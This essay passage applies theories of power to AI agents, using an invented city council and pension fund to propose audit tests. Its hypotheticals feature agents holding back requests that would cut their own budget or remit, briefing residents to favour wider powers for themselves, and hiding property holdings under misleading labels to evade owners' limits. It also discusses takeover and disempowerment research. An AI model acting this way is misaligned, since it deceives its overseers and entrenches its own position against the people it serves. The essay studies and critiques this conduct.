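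Lukes's conclusion follows from this only if agents alone hold social power, an agent must be able to form its own goals, and large models can't. The last premise fits a chatbot that summarises a report better than a coding agent that works on a task for hours and tries another route when the first fails. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) mentions a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human making that move at one in 10,000, and it had found the move by playing against itself rather than by imitating people. But AlphaGo's makers had given it the goal of winning, so the move is evidence that AI systems can find new means to a goal, not that they form new goals.

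It is less clear that power requires goals of one's own. A loan officer who pursues only the goals her bank sets still has some power over applicants. The comparison with bureaucracies also raises a problem for Lukes, who accepts that collective agents have power. A tax office has no mind apart from its staff, yet it can secure compliance. Lukes could reply that a tax office at least consists of people who can answer for what it does. That is a good reason to keep looking for responsible people, but someone can have power without being responsible for its effects, as when a toddler determines when a household sleeps.

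*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues more directly that the makers are in charge. It says that companies set the purposes of AI systems from outside, that any randomness in a system's output comes from a decision made during development, and that manufacturers modify systems that fail to serve their purpose. It concludes that talk of AI agency diverts attention from the organisations responsible. This worry is sound, but the point about randomness proves little, because a company that builds a dice roll into its product does not choose the number that comes up. The claim about modification is more useful because an observer can check whether the modifications work.

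### Power without moral agency

The philosopher Seth Lazar requires much less for power than Lukes does. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), his standard is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A need not be conscious or morally responsible. A system that follows rules its owner wrote is a tool, and the owner holds the power. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and at too large a scale for its makers to control, the system itself may hold the power. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of this.

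They may be clear cases for only some of what they do. Lazar also points out that when an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity, the company that made it is governing its users. That refusal follows a company policy, but the way a chatbot explains a war or a pension scheme may not follow any. An observer should therefore specify the scope, as Dahl recommended, before asking whose power it is.

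Most of the disagreement is about "effective control". Suppose the developer of the fund's agents could remove their leaning towards property within a week but has never noticed it. It is unclear from Lazar's conditions whether this counts as control. Lukes would probably call the developer powerful, because he holds that people can have power they never use and can be responsible for failing to act. If the developer notices the leaning, tries to remove it and fails, it is much harder to say that the developer is in charge.

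The influence may be hard to notice because its effect on each person can be tiny. Lazar gives the example of a slight influence on every voter in an evenly divided country. If ten million people vote and a chatbot raises each one's chance of choosing the blue party from 50 to 50.2 per cent, the blue party can expect to win by 40,000 votes, though no voter could detect the influence from her own conversations.

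### The fourth actor in the room

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. They argue that we already treat companies and governments as actors because people have to deal with them, and that we should do the same with AI. Something functions as an actor, by their criterion, if others must organise their behaviour around its operations, must respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. One of their examples is a bank that freezes an account because a fraud detection system flagged it. Markets don't qualify, because a market is the combined result of many actors' behaviour and makes no identifiable decisions of its own.

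A traffic light meets this criterion. Drivers plan around it, treat red as an instruction and can't easily override it, and it has clear boundaries and distinct outputs. Yet the power belongs to whoever sets the timing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that the AI systems they have in mind are also opaque and hard to remove, which they list among the qualities of a societal actor. But these qualities show only that people depend on a system and struggle to understand it, which could also be true of an old traffic control system whose designers have retired. The proposal helps identify where people have lost control, but is less useful for determining who gained it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also cite Lukes's 2005 edition when they call AI systems "power-wielding entities in their own right", a description Lukes rejects in his preface.

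The law can treat an output as a decision without treating the machine as an actor. In *SCHUFA*, the duties fell on the agency that computed the credit score. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) likewise places the power with people, though not necessarily with the developer. It argues that the old gap between formal authority and actual control remains with AI agents, but now matters most at the point where someone designs and configures the agent. At the pension fund, that person could be a contractor who wrote two pages of instructions that no board member has read.

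In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant changed their rating of general-purpose AI developers from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for the loss of human agency, because developers define the objectives and constraints that come before everyone else's choices. But being responsible doesn't necessarily mean holding the power, since a developer may be responsible for a leaning in its AI that it can no longer remove.

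### What humans would have to lose

People who warn of an AI takeover usually argue that AI systems will seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales grants for the sake of argument that they will seek and gain power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. The answer depends on the kind of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more, and so can her patients. Power-over is power as Dahl defined it. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination", and someone always loses by it. The argument about resources shows at most that AI systems will gain power-to, so concluding directly that they will have power over us confuses the two meanings.

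If the fund's agents double their computing budget from 40 to 80 million, the increase alone doesn't show whether they gained at the board's expense. If the board wanted better analyses and got them, both sides can do more than before. But the agents did gain at the board's expense if they got the money by offering it a choice between 80 million and nothing.

Bales finds two better arguments, but each needs further premises. The first is that AI systems might seek control over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This assumes the systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that people are useless and harmless to them. The argument also works best if force would serve the systems better than trade. The second is that AI systems might take so many resources that too little is left for people to live well. This is most likely if their goals have no limit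 in time or scale, as with a trading system built to make as much money as possible for ever rather than to judge one trade in the next minute. Bales considers the case for these premises speculative and the matter unsettled.

He also mentions two ways for humans to lose power without any AI system seizing it. A small group of people might use AI to take power from everyone else, or AI might make the world so complicated that nobody could understand or steer it. A measure that records only how much influence ordinary people have lost could not distinguish either case from an AI takeover. The RAND proposal to count decisive coalitions does better because it also records who belongs to them.

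### When nobody is in charge

Lazar opens his chapter with a remark by the philosopher John Dewey that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". If so, it would be a mistake to look for a ruler at all. The political theorist Clarissa Hayward and Lukes debated this possibility in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue about American housing that does not mention AI. The title comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver answers that he has orders from the bank, that the bank has orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

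Poor and black Americans in older cities have long struggled to find decent housing. Lukes counts this as an effect of power to the extent that identifiable people, such as landlords who discriminate or officials who could change the zoning rules, could have made a difference by acting differently, alone or together. He attributes the rest to structure. Someone whom the structure leaves no choice has no power and only passes on the effects of that structure.

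Hayward answers that people made these structures and could change them, so anyone who studies power should criticise them even when no individual is at fault. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the loans on nearly a third of new American housing, but less than 2 per cent of those loans went to African Americans. Its officials plainly had power. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but homeowners who only wanted low taxes and a secure investment sustained the pattern.

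AI agents could become part of such a structure. Suppose ten pension funds would all like to bring back human analysts. Any fund that did so alone would have higher costs and lose a fifth of its members to the others, but none would lose members if all ten did it together. No single board can change the arrangement. On Lukes's view, the boards still have power if they could realistically agree to act together, and so does a regulator that could require it. On Hayward's view, the arrangement limits what the members can have, and that matters whether or not anyone is to blame. Lukes's view gives an observer the more definite task of finding someone who could have acted otherwise, but Hayward's gives her a reason to keep working on the problem if she finds no one.

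People who say they had no choice may be wrong or making excuses. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials said their response was slow because the Constitution made state and local authorities the first to respond. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request and sent help. Sending supplies is legally much simpler than sending combat troops, so his example doesn't settle what the Pentagon could have done, but it suggests a way to check such claims. If a developer says competition forces it to keep its agents as they are, an observer can look at what happened to a similar company that changed its agents.

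### Is pre-emption a fourth face?

In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that AI has produced a form of power that the first three faces don't cover. Pre-emptive power works by forecasting likely events and shaping the outcome in advance. A system collects data, predicts several possible futures, decides which of them matter, prepares a response and triggers it when certain conditions are met. By the time a doctor, a trader or a voter makes a visible decision, the system may already have removed some of the possibilities. They say the older theories assumed that human institutions set the conditions for decisions and changed them at roughly human speed.

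Much of the idea of pre-emptive power is familiar from earlier theories. Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions also stop a challenge before anyone votes on it, and the rule of anticipated reactions describes people who act on how they expect others to react. A manager who hears that his staff may form a union and moves the likely organisers to different offices is using pre-emptive power without AI. Tumin and Edelmann concede that AI systems "always reflect prior choices about design, connection, and control". If people still choose which systems to build and for whose purposes, human institutions still set the conditions for decisions, though those conditions change faster.

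The idea of pre-emption does expose a weakness in the agenda test, which starts from an existing grievance. Suppose the fund's agents need to cut payments and predict that 200 members will object, so they spread the cut over 12 months to keep anyone from noticing. A survey would find no grievance because none formed, so the second face misses this case. Lukes's third face arguably covers it, since the agents have shaped what the members perceive. Pre-emption is therefore better understood as a method that can serve any of the three faces than as a fourth face.

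An observer needs the agents' forecasts to detect it. She could let the agents phase in the cut for 100 of the 200 members, chosen by lot, and cut the other 100 members' payments all at once. If 30 of the members who got the sudden cut complain and 6 of the others do, the agents' timing prevented about 24 complaints per 100 members. The observer would also have to find out why the gradual cut drew fewer complaints. If it gave people time to adjust their spending, it may have met a real need. If those members object as strongly as the others once she tells them the total cut, the agents had only hidden its size. Tumin and Edelmann wrote their issues paper for discussion and did not test their idea.

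### Whose wishes the outcomes follow

An observer should check that an AI agent is acting, rather than a person posing as one, before asking whose aims the agent serves. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Autoreflection* (2026) recounts that within days the technology press went from announcing the arrival of human-level AI to reporting that people could control accounts and pose as agents. A later study by Ning Li separated human influence from the agents' own behaviour and found that tens of thousands of agents had also acted on their own, so both early stories were partly right.

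Knowing who gains can help an observer decide whom to suspect of holding power, but it is weak evidence that they hold it. The developer may earn fees, the agents may get more computing power, and some funds may do better than others. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) predicts that people with many good agents will have more power than people with few or poor ones, so the winners may be other users rather than the developer or the AI. Any of them could also be lucky in Barry's sense.

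She can go further by changing what one party wants and seeing whether the outcome changes to match. The writers discussed here did not design this test, but it builds on Nagel's idea about preferences. Suppose 40 funds use the same model and hold an average of 60 per cent of their money in property. The table shows invented figures for the share in property a year after each of three changes, tried separately.

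| What fixes the share | Owners ask for much less property | Developer retrains the model to favour less | Funds switch to another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners' wishes | 20% | 58% | 59% |
| The developer's wishes | 57% | 20% | 25% |
| The model's leaning | 57% | 56% | 25% |
| None of these | 57% | 56% | 58% |

In the second row, the developer can change the share and the owners can't. This shows that the developer has power only if it intended the change. If an update meant to make the model faster happened to cut the share to 20 per cent, the developer would have caused the fall without controlling it. In the third row, the same model leads to about the same share whatever its owners and its developer ask for. The last row might describe a tax rule that makes every fund without property fall behind its rivals, so that owners who ask for less soon change their minds.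 The observer should then look at who could change the rule, since a legislature may have the power that she didn't find among owners and developers. She should also check that the two models lean differently, because otherwise switching between them won't change the share and the third row will look like the last.

A model trained on too many favourable articles about property may recommend it out of bias, without working towards anything. An observer can test for an aim by putting an obstacle in the model's way. Suppose the owners limit the fund's total exposure to property, including shares in property companies, to 30 per cent. A model that was only biased would probably keep to the limit. If the agents in many funds reported 30 per cent but held another 25 per cent under misleading labels, they would be working around their owners to get a particular result. If the developer had also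 tried and failed to stop this, the case would come close to meeting Lazar's conditions, and it would be hard to maintain that the agents were only passing on what humans had written.

Even then, the owners in the third row could cut the share to 25 per cent by switching models. The agents' power over these owners depends on whether the owners can afford to switch. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, include such costs in a proposed measure of power between four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. For each pair, the index would record the base, means, scope and amount of one group's power over the other, as Dahl recommended, and the costs to both sides. Kim and colleagues reject a single figure for a group's total power because a group may be strong in one respect and weak in another. They have not yet collected data, and recommend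 several rounds of expert surveys to settle what to count.

The index deliberately leaves out any power that algorithms might have, although Lazar co-wrote it. It could show that the technology sector was gaining power relative to governments, but not that the sector was losing control of its own models. The index could still help at the pension fund. If changing developers would cost the fund 1 million, the board can get rid of agents that ignore it. At 500 million, the board may have to keep them, and the developer can ask a high price for its help whether or not it can control the agents.

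## A city council put through all three tests

The city in this example and all its figures are invented. Its residents own the water and electricity companies and elect a council, which makes the final decision on everything the city does. AI agents sort residents' requests, draft proposals for the council and carry out whatever it approves. They also write most of what residents read about city business.

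Real cities have given AI parts of this work. According to Jones Walker's *AI in City Hall* (2026), local governments use AI to draft agendas, summarise public comments and screen applications. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an AI tool from a Google incubator to collect the views of 8,000 residents on its 25-year growth plan.

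An auditor puts the invented city through the three tests and gets these results:

| Test | What the auditor counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Disputes with the agents that the council won | 36 of 40, out of 1,000 proposals |
| Agenda | Residents' requests that the agents passed on to the council | 130 of 400 |
| Agenda | Requests that deserved a hearing, in a sample of 100 from the other 270 | 30 |
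| Preference | Residents who favour a wider remit for the agents | 70% after briefings by agents, 45% after briefings by human staff |

### Thirty-six wins in forty disputes

The council won 90 per cent of its 40 disputes with the agents. If those disputes are representative, its usual success rate is probably between 77 and 96 per cent. On this evidence, the agents don't come close to meeting Dahl's 1958 conditions for a ruling group.

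The 960 undisputed proposals are harder to interpret. The agents may have drafted what the council wanted, or the law may have dictated most of the routine business, in which case the council was only lucky, in Barry's sense. The councillors may also have approved proposals they would have refused if they had understood them.

To find out, the auditor could draw 100 of the 960 at random and have independent analysts go through each one with the councillors. If the councillors find five that they would have refused, that implies about 48 among all 960. Counting these as wins for the agents would lower the council's record from 90 per cent (36 out of 40) to 41 per cent (36 out of 88). Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from 16 to 108, which would put the council's record between 64 and 24 per cent.

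The auditor should also ask why the agents gave way 36 times. Like the man who halts for Bachrach and Baratz's sentry, they may have done so to avoid a penalty or because they accepted the order as reasonable. Agents that give way only because the council could replace them might stop giving way once the city couldn't run without them. To test this, the auditor could tell copies of the agents that the city can no longer replace them and see whether they still accept a refusal.

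### Requests that never reached the council

The sample contained 30 deserving requests, which suggests that about 81 of the 270 requests the agents held back were deserving, give or take about 19. Some mistakes are expected when sorting 400 requests, but 27 of the 30 would have cut the agents' budget or remit, compared with 13 of the 130 requests the agents passed on. The next table extends the sample to all 270.

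| Requests that deserved a hearing | Passed on | Held back (estimate) | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cut the agents' budget or remit | 13 | 73 | 15% |
| All others | 117 | 8 | 94% |

Sampling error can't explain this difference, since the 15 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 19. The table counts every request the agents passed on as deserving a hearing. If a fifth of the 117 didn't, the 94 per cent would fall only to 92.

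The explanation could still be innocent, since the 27 requests might all have come from one campaign and repeated demands the council had already heard in the other 13. The auditor can check by grouping the requests by demand. If the 27 contain six demands that appear nowhere in the 13, the council has missed six issues.

The agents may also have had a general rule, such as holding back every request for a budget cut until the council sets the next budget. To test this, the auditor could rewrite each request so that the cut falls on street cleaning instead, and give both versions to separate copies of the agents. If they pass on most of the street-cleaning versions and few of the originals, the rule is not the reason. The reviewers' grades might also be biased if they dislike the agents and know which requests the agents held back. They should grade a mixture of held-back and passed-on requests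 without knowing which is which.

A third possibility is that the council told the agents to keep such requests away because it didn't want to debate them. In that case, the agents would be carrying out the council's wishes at the residents' expense. The auditor would need to read the agents' instructions and ask the councillors what they knew.

Real councils sometimes take up such challenges. In November 2026, *Portland City Council to Weigh One-Year Moratorium on New AI Tools* in The Portland Focal reported that a proposal to pause new AI tools in Portland's government was going to the city council. In the invented city, a deserving request of this kind would have had about a 15 per cent chance of reaching the council.

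### A gap of 25 points

The auditor randomly assigned 200 residents to be briefed by the agents and 200 to be briefed by the human staff. Afterwards, 140 people in the first group and 90 in the second favoured a wider remit for the agents. The gap of 25 percentage points, give or take about 9, is very unlikely to be chance. It shows that residents' views depend on who briefs them, but it doesn't show which briefing was better.

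The agents may have told residents something useful that the staff left out, for example that the city now repairs burst pipes in half the time. The staff may also have made the agents look worse than they are, because staff could lose their jobs if the agents were given a wider remit. A third group that received no briefing would help show which briefing changed residents' views. If 68 per cent of that group favoured the wider remit, that would suggest the staff had lowered support rather than that the agents had raised it.

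Another explanation is that the agents write more persuasively, whatever the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive than elite debaters on issues in which the models had no stake. The auditor could run the same experiment on library opening hours. If the gap is again about 25 points, the agents' interest in their own remit probably doesn't explain it.

Bachrach and Baratz called authority "false" when people follow someone because they wrongly believe he could back up what he says with reasons. The auditor could also test for this by picking 20 claims at random from each set of briefings and asking for the evidence. If the staff can support 18 of their claims and the agents only 11, better information is a poor explanation for the gap. If the agents can support 19, it is a much better explanation, though they could still have left out whatever counted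 against them. Residents should therefore also hear both sides before giving a final answer.

A warning would take less work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two kinds of warning. The general one said that AI models can be biased and can have motives besides giving accurate information, and the specific one also said which answer the AI had been instructed to argue for. In the invented city, the auditor could tell half the residents in the agents' group that the agents would gain from a wider remit. But a warning may lead people to reject good arguments along with bad ones, so a fall in support would not prove that the agents had misled anyone.

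### How one bias conceals another

The council won 36 of its 40 disputes, but the agenda test also considers requests that never reached it. If the agents had passed on the 73 or so deserving requests that threatened them, and each had led to a dispute with the council, there would have been about 113 disputes. The council might have won all the extra ones or none of them, so its record could have been anything from 36 to 109 wins, or from 32 to 96 per cent.

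It isn't obvious which is more likely. The agents had most reason to hold back the challenges they expected to lose, so the council may well have been strong enough to win those disputes. In that case, it would deserve its good result on the decision test but still have no say over the agents' budget, because it never got the chance to use its strength.

Shaped preferences affect the agenda test in a similar way. Suppose the agents brief the whole city, and 30 per cent of residents do not favour the wider remit, compared with 55 per cent if human staff had briefed them. Residents sent in about 86 deserving requests to cut the agents' budget or remit. If unconvinced residents write in at a constant rate, human briefings would have led to about 158. If the agents had persuaded all but 3 per cent of the city, residents would have sent only about nine, and the agents could have passed on all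 nine and done perfectly on the test. Lukes had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that power is most effective when it is least observable.

Studies of human campaigns have found similar connections. In *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) discusses a comparison of human rights struggles in six countries, which described the forms of power as "nested" inside one another. In Kenya, for example, the official process for changing land policy operated within hidden networks of patronage. In Ghana, a minister's formal power over a domestic violence bill was linked to attitudes he had absorbed. Gaventa warns that a strategy aimed at only one form of power often strengthens another.

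The invented council could easily make this mistake. After reading the audit, it might order the agents to pass on all 400 requests. Councillors without time to read them all would ask the agents for summaries, and the agents would then control how the council sees every request, including the 130 it used to read in full.

### Two more cities

A second invented city has the same decision record but an unbiased agenda. Its agents also forward 130 of 400 requests, 13 of which would cut the agents' budget or remit. Reviewers sample 100 of the other 270 and find ten that deserved a hearing, one of which would have made such a cut. By the same method as before, the agents forward 83 per cent of deserving requests, whether or not the requests threaten them.

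Here the 36 wins are much better evidence that the council is in charge, because challenges to the agents do reach it. The auditor can look at what happened to the 13 that did. But finding one such request in a sample of 100 leaves the total among the 270 uncertain. There could be as many as 12, in which case the agents would have passed on only about half of the requests that threatened them. Since the verdict depends on this figure, the auditor should have the reviewers read all 270.

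A third city has the same figures as the first, but its residents voted to let the agents set the agenda for two years. Any resident who collects 500 signatures can put an item before the council, and the residents can end the arrangement at any time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) would not count this temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment, which it defines as requiring both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back.

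An authority can be hollow without being permanently lost, so the auditor still has to find out what the residents agreed to. They may have wanted the agents to remove duplicates and requests about matters outside the city's control without agreeing to let the agents shield their own budget. If the city publishes the figures and the residents still renew the arrangement, it is much more plausible that the agents are filtering requests with the residents' consent.

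The renewal vote would prove less if the agents had written the information that residents read beforehand. If residents vote the way they answered in the preference test, 70 per cent will approve the arrangement after reading the agents' briefings, but only 45 per cent will after reading the staff's, and it will be rejected. Even that defeat is uncertain, because the 45 per cent could be as high as 52. The quality of the third city's delegation therefore depends on the briefings residents read before the vote.

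The auditor also needs to know whether the residents can take the agenda back. Boudreaux told RAND in an interview that a loss of human agency might become irreversible, partly because AI systems already in control would have to choose to give power back. Residents of the third city could test this by collecting 500 signatures for a minor item and asking a human clerk to count them and put the item before the council. If only the agents can check signatures, the residents need the agents' cooperation to overrule them.

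### Which test to run first

*Two Faces of Power* recommended that a researcher start with the mobilisation of bias in an institution rather than its decisions. Bachrach and Baratz went further in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), their reply to Debnam. They wrote that in a reasonably stable political system, power belongs mainly to those who shape the prevailing norms, precedents and procedures, rather than to those who make decisions or set agendas. By that reasoning, the auditor should find out who wrote the rules for sorting requests before measuring how the agents applied them.

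Looking at the decision record first is practical because the city already has one and it takes little effort to read. If the council had lost 36 of the 40 disputes, that result would be informative by itself, since nothing the auditor discovered about the agenda would change it. A good result is only provisional until the auditor has done the other two tests.

The auditor should also ask residents what they want before publishing anything about the requests. News that the agents had held back 73 deserving challenges to themselves could quickly turn residents against giving the agents a wider remit, and the auditor would then be measuring the effect of the scandal. Once the auditor has recorded residents' views and finished the briefings, the missing requests can go to the council. The auditor can then run a second decision test on the disputes that the agents had prevented.

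The results will go out of date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so later conversations keep changing what a check at launch measured. If councillors ask for a second opinion on half of the agents' proposals in the first year but only a twentieth in the fifth, a good result from the first year is weak evidence about the fifth.

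### Who can be the auditor

Everyone in the invented city has an interest in the results. The council wants to hear that it is in charge, the human staff may want their work back, and the company that supplies the agents wants to keep the contract. The agents hold the records and draft the city budget, which would normally include the auditor's pay. An outside AI system could help read the records, but if it runs on the same model, it may share the agents' view of which requests matter.

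Cities that examine their AI mostly do it themselves. WSFL's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns* reports that San Jose reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents, and that Lebanon, New Hampshire, publishes a list of every AI tool it uses. Both practices are useful, but the list doesn't show what a tool left out, and a city may review its own choices leniently.

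A state auditor or a university would be more independent, as long as its funding didn't pass through the agents' budget. Either could ask a panel of residents chosen by lot to judge which requests deserved a hearing, since that judgment depends partly on values. The auditor would also need the residents' original messages. Jones Walker notes that under Florida's broad public records law, AI prompts, outputs, chat histories and logs may count as public records, depending on what they contain and how officials use them. Without such a law, the city would have to require access to the messages in its contract with the supplier.

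Even the full log could be incomplete. With the council's permission, the auditor could send 50 harmless test requests from ordinary addresses and check whether they appear in the log. If only 45 do, the log may be missing a tenth of what residents send, which would make the true total about 444 instead of 400. The auditor couldn't sample the other 44, whether the agents lost them by accident or on purpose.

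PYMNTS also describes Urban Institute guidance, which argues that states and localities need governance structures before they put AI agents into public services. It makes sense to set up audits beforehand too, because once a council relies on the agents, they may make it hard to bring in an independent auditor.

### Hollow in one domain or throughout

Suppose the four disputes the first city's council lost were all about the agents' own budget or remit, and the 36 it won were about roads, water and parks. Four cases are too few to prove much on their own, but they would fit the results of the agenda test. The council would then govern the city's ordinary business but not the agents.

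Bachrach and Baratz described power of this kind by its scope, its weight (how much it affects the things people value) and its domain (the number of people affected). They gave the example of the chairman of the House of Representatives' tax committee, whose power is mainly limited to fiscal affairs but is immense there and reaches a vast number of people. The agents' power in the first city also looks narrow in scope but considerable in weight. Calling the council's authority simply "hollow" or "real" would leave this out.

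*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also rejects all-or-nothing verdicts. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it in one domain or at one level while keeping it elsewhere. A council that lets agents choose which pipe to replace can still decide how much the city spends on water. The first city's council, by contrast, wins arguments about pipes but may have lost control of the higher-level question of what the agents are allowed to do.

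This makes the failure more serious than an equally large bias about parks. Agents that can keep the council from narrowing their remit may be able to hold on to anything the council gives them later. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance* that each time institutions bypass people, those people become less able to contest later decisions. That is a prediction, and a council that loses control of one matter could just as easily become more careful about the rest.

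An auditor can check whether the bias is spreading by repeating the tests for each department. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking human participation across domains over time, because each change may not look catastrophic on its own. Suppose the agents passed on 94 per cent of deserving requests about water in the first year, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third. The bias would be spreading, and the council would have reason to act before it lost control of water as well. If the figure stayed at 94 per cent, the auditor could fairly conclude that the council's authority was hollow over the agents but real over water. Its authority would be hollow overall only if it had lost control of most of the matters it cares about, or if the agents could use the matter it had lost to take over the others.

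The auditor also has to say whose authority the verdict is about. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. If the council did tell the agents to keep budget complaints away, its own authority is real but the residents' authority is hollow. The residents own the utilities and elect the council, but they can't get it to discuss what the agents cost.
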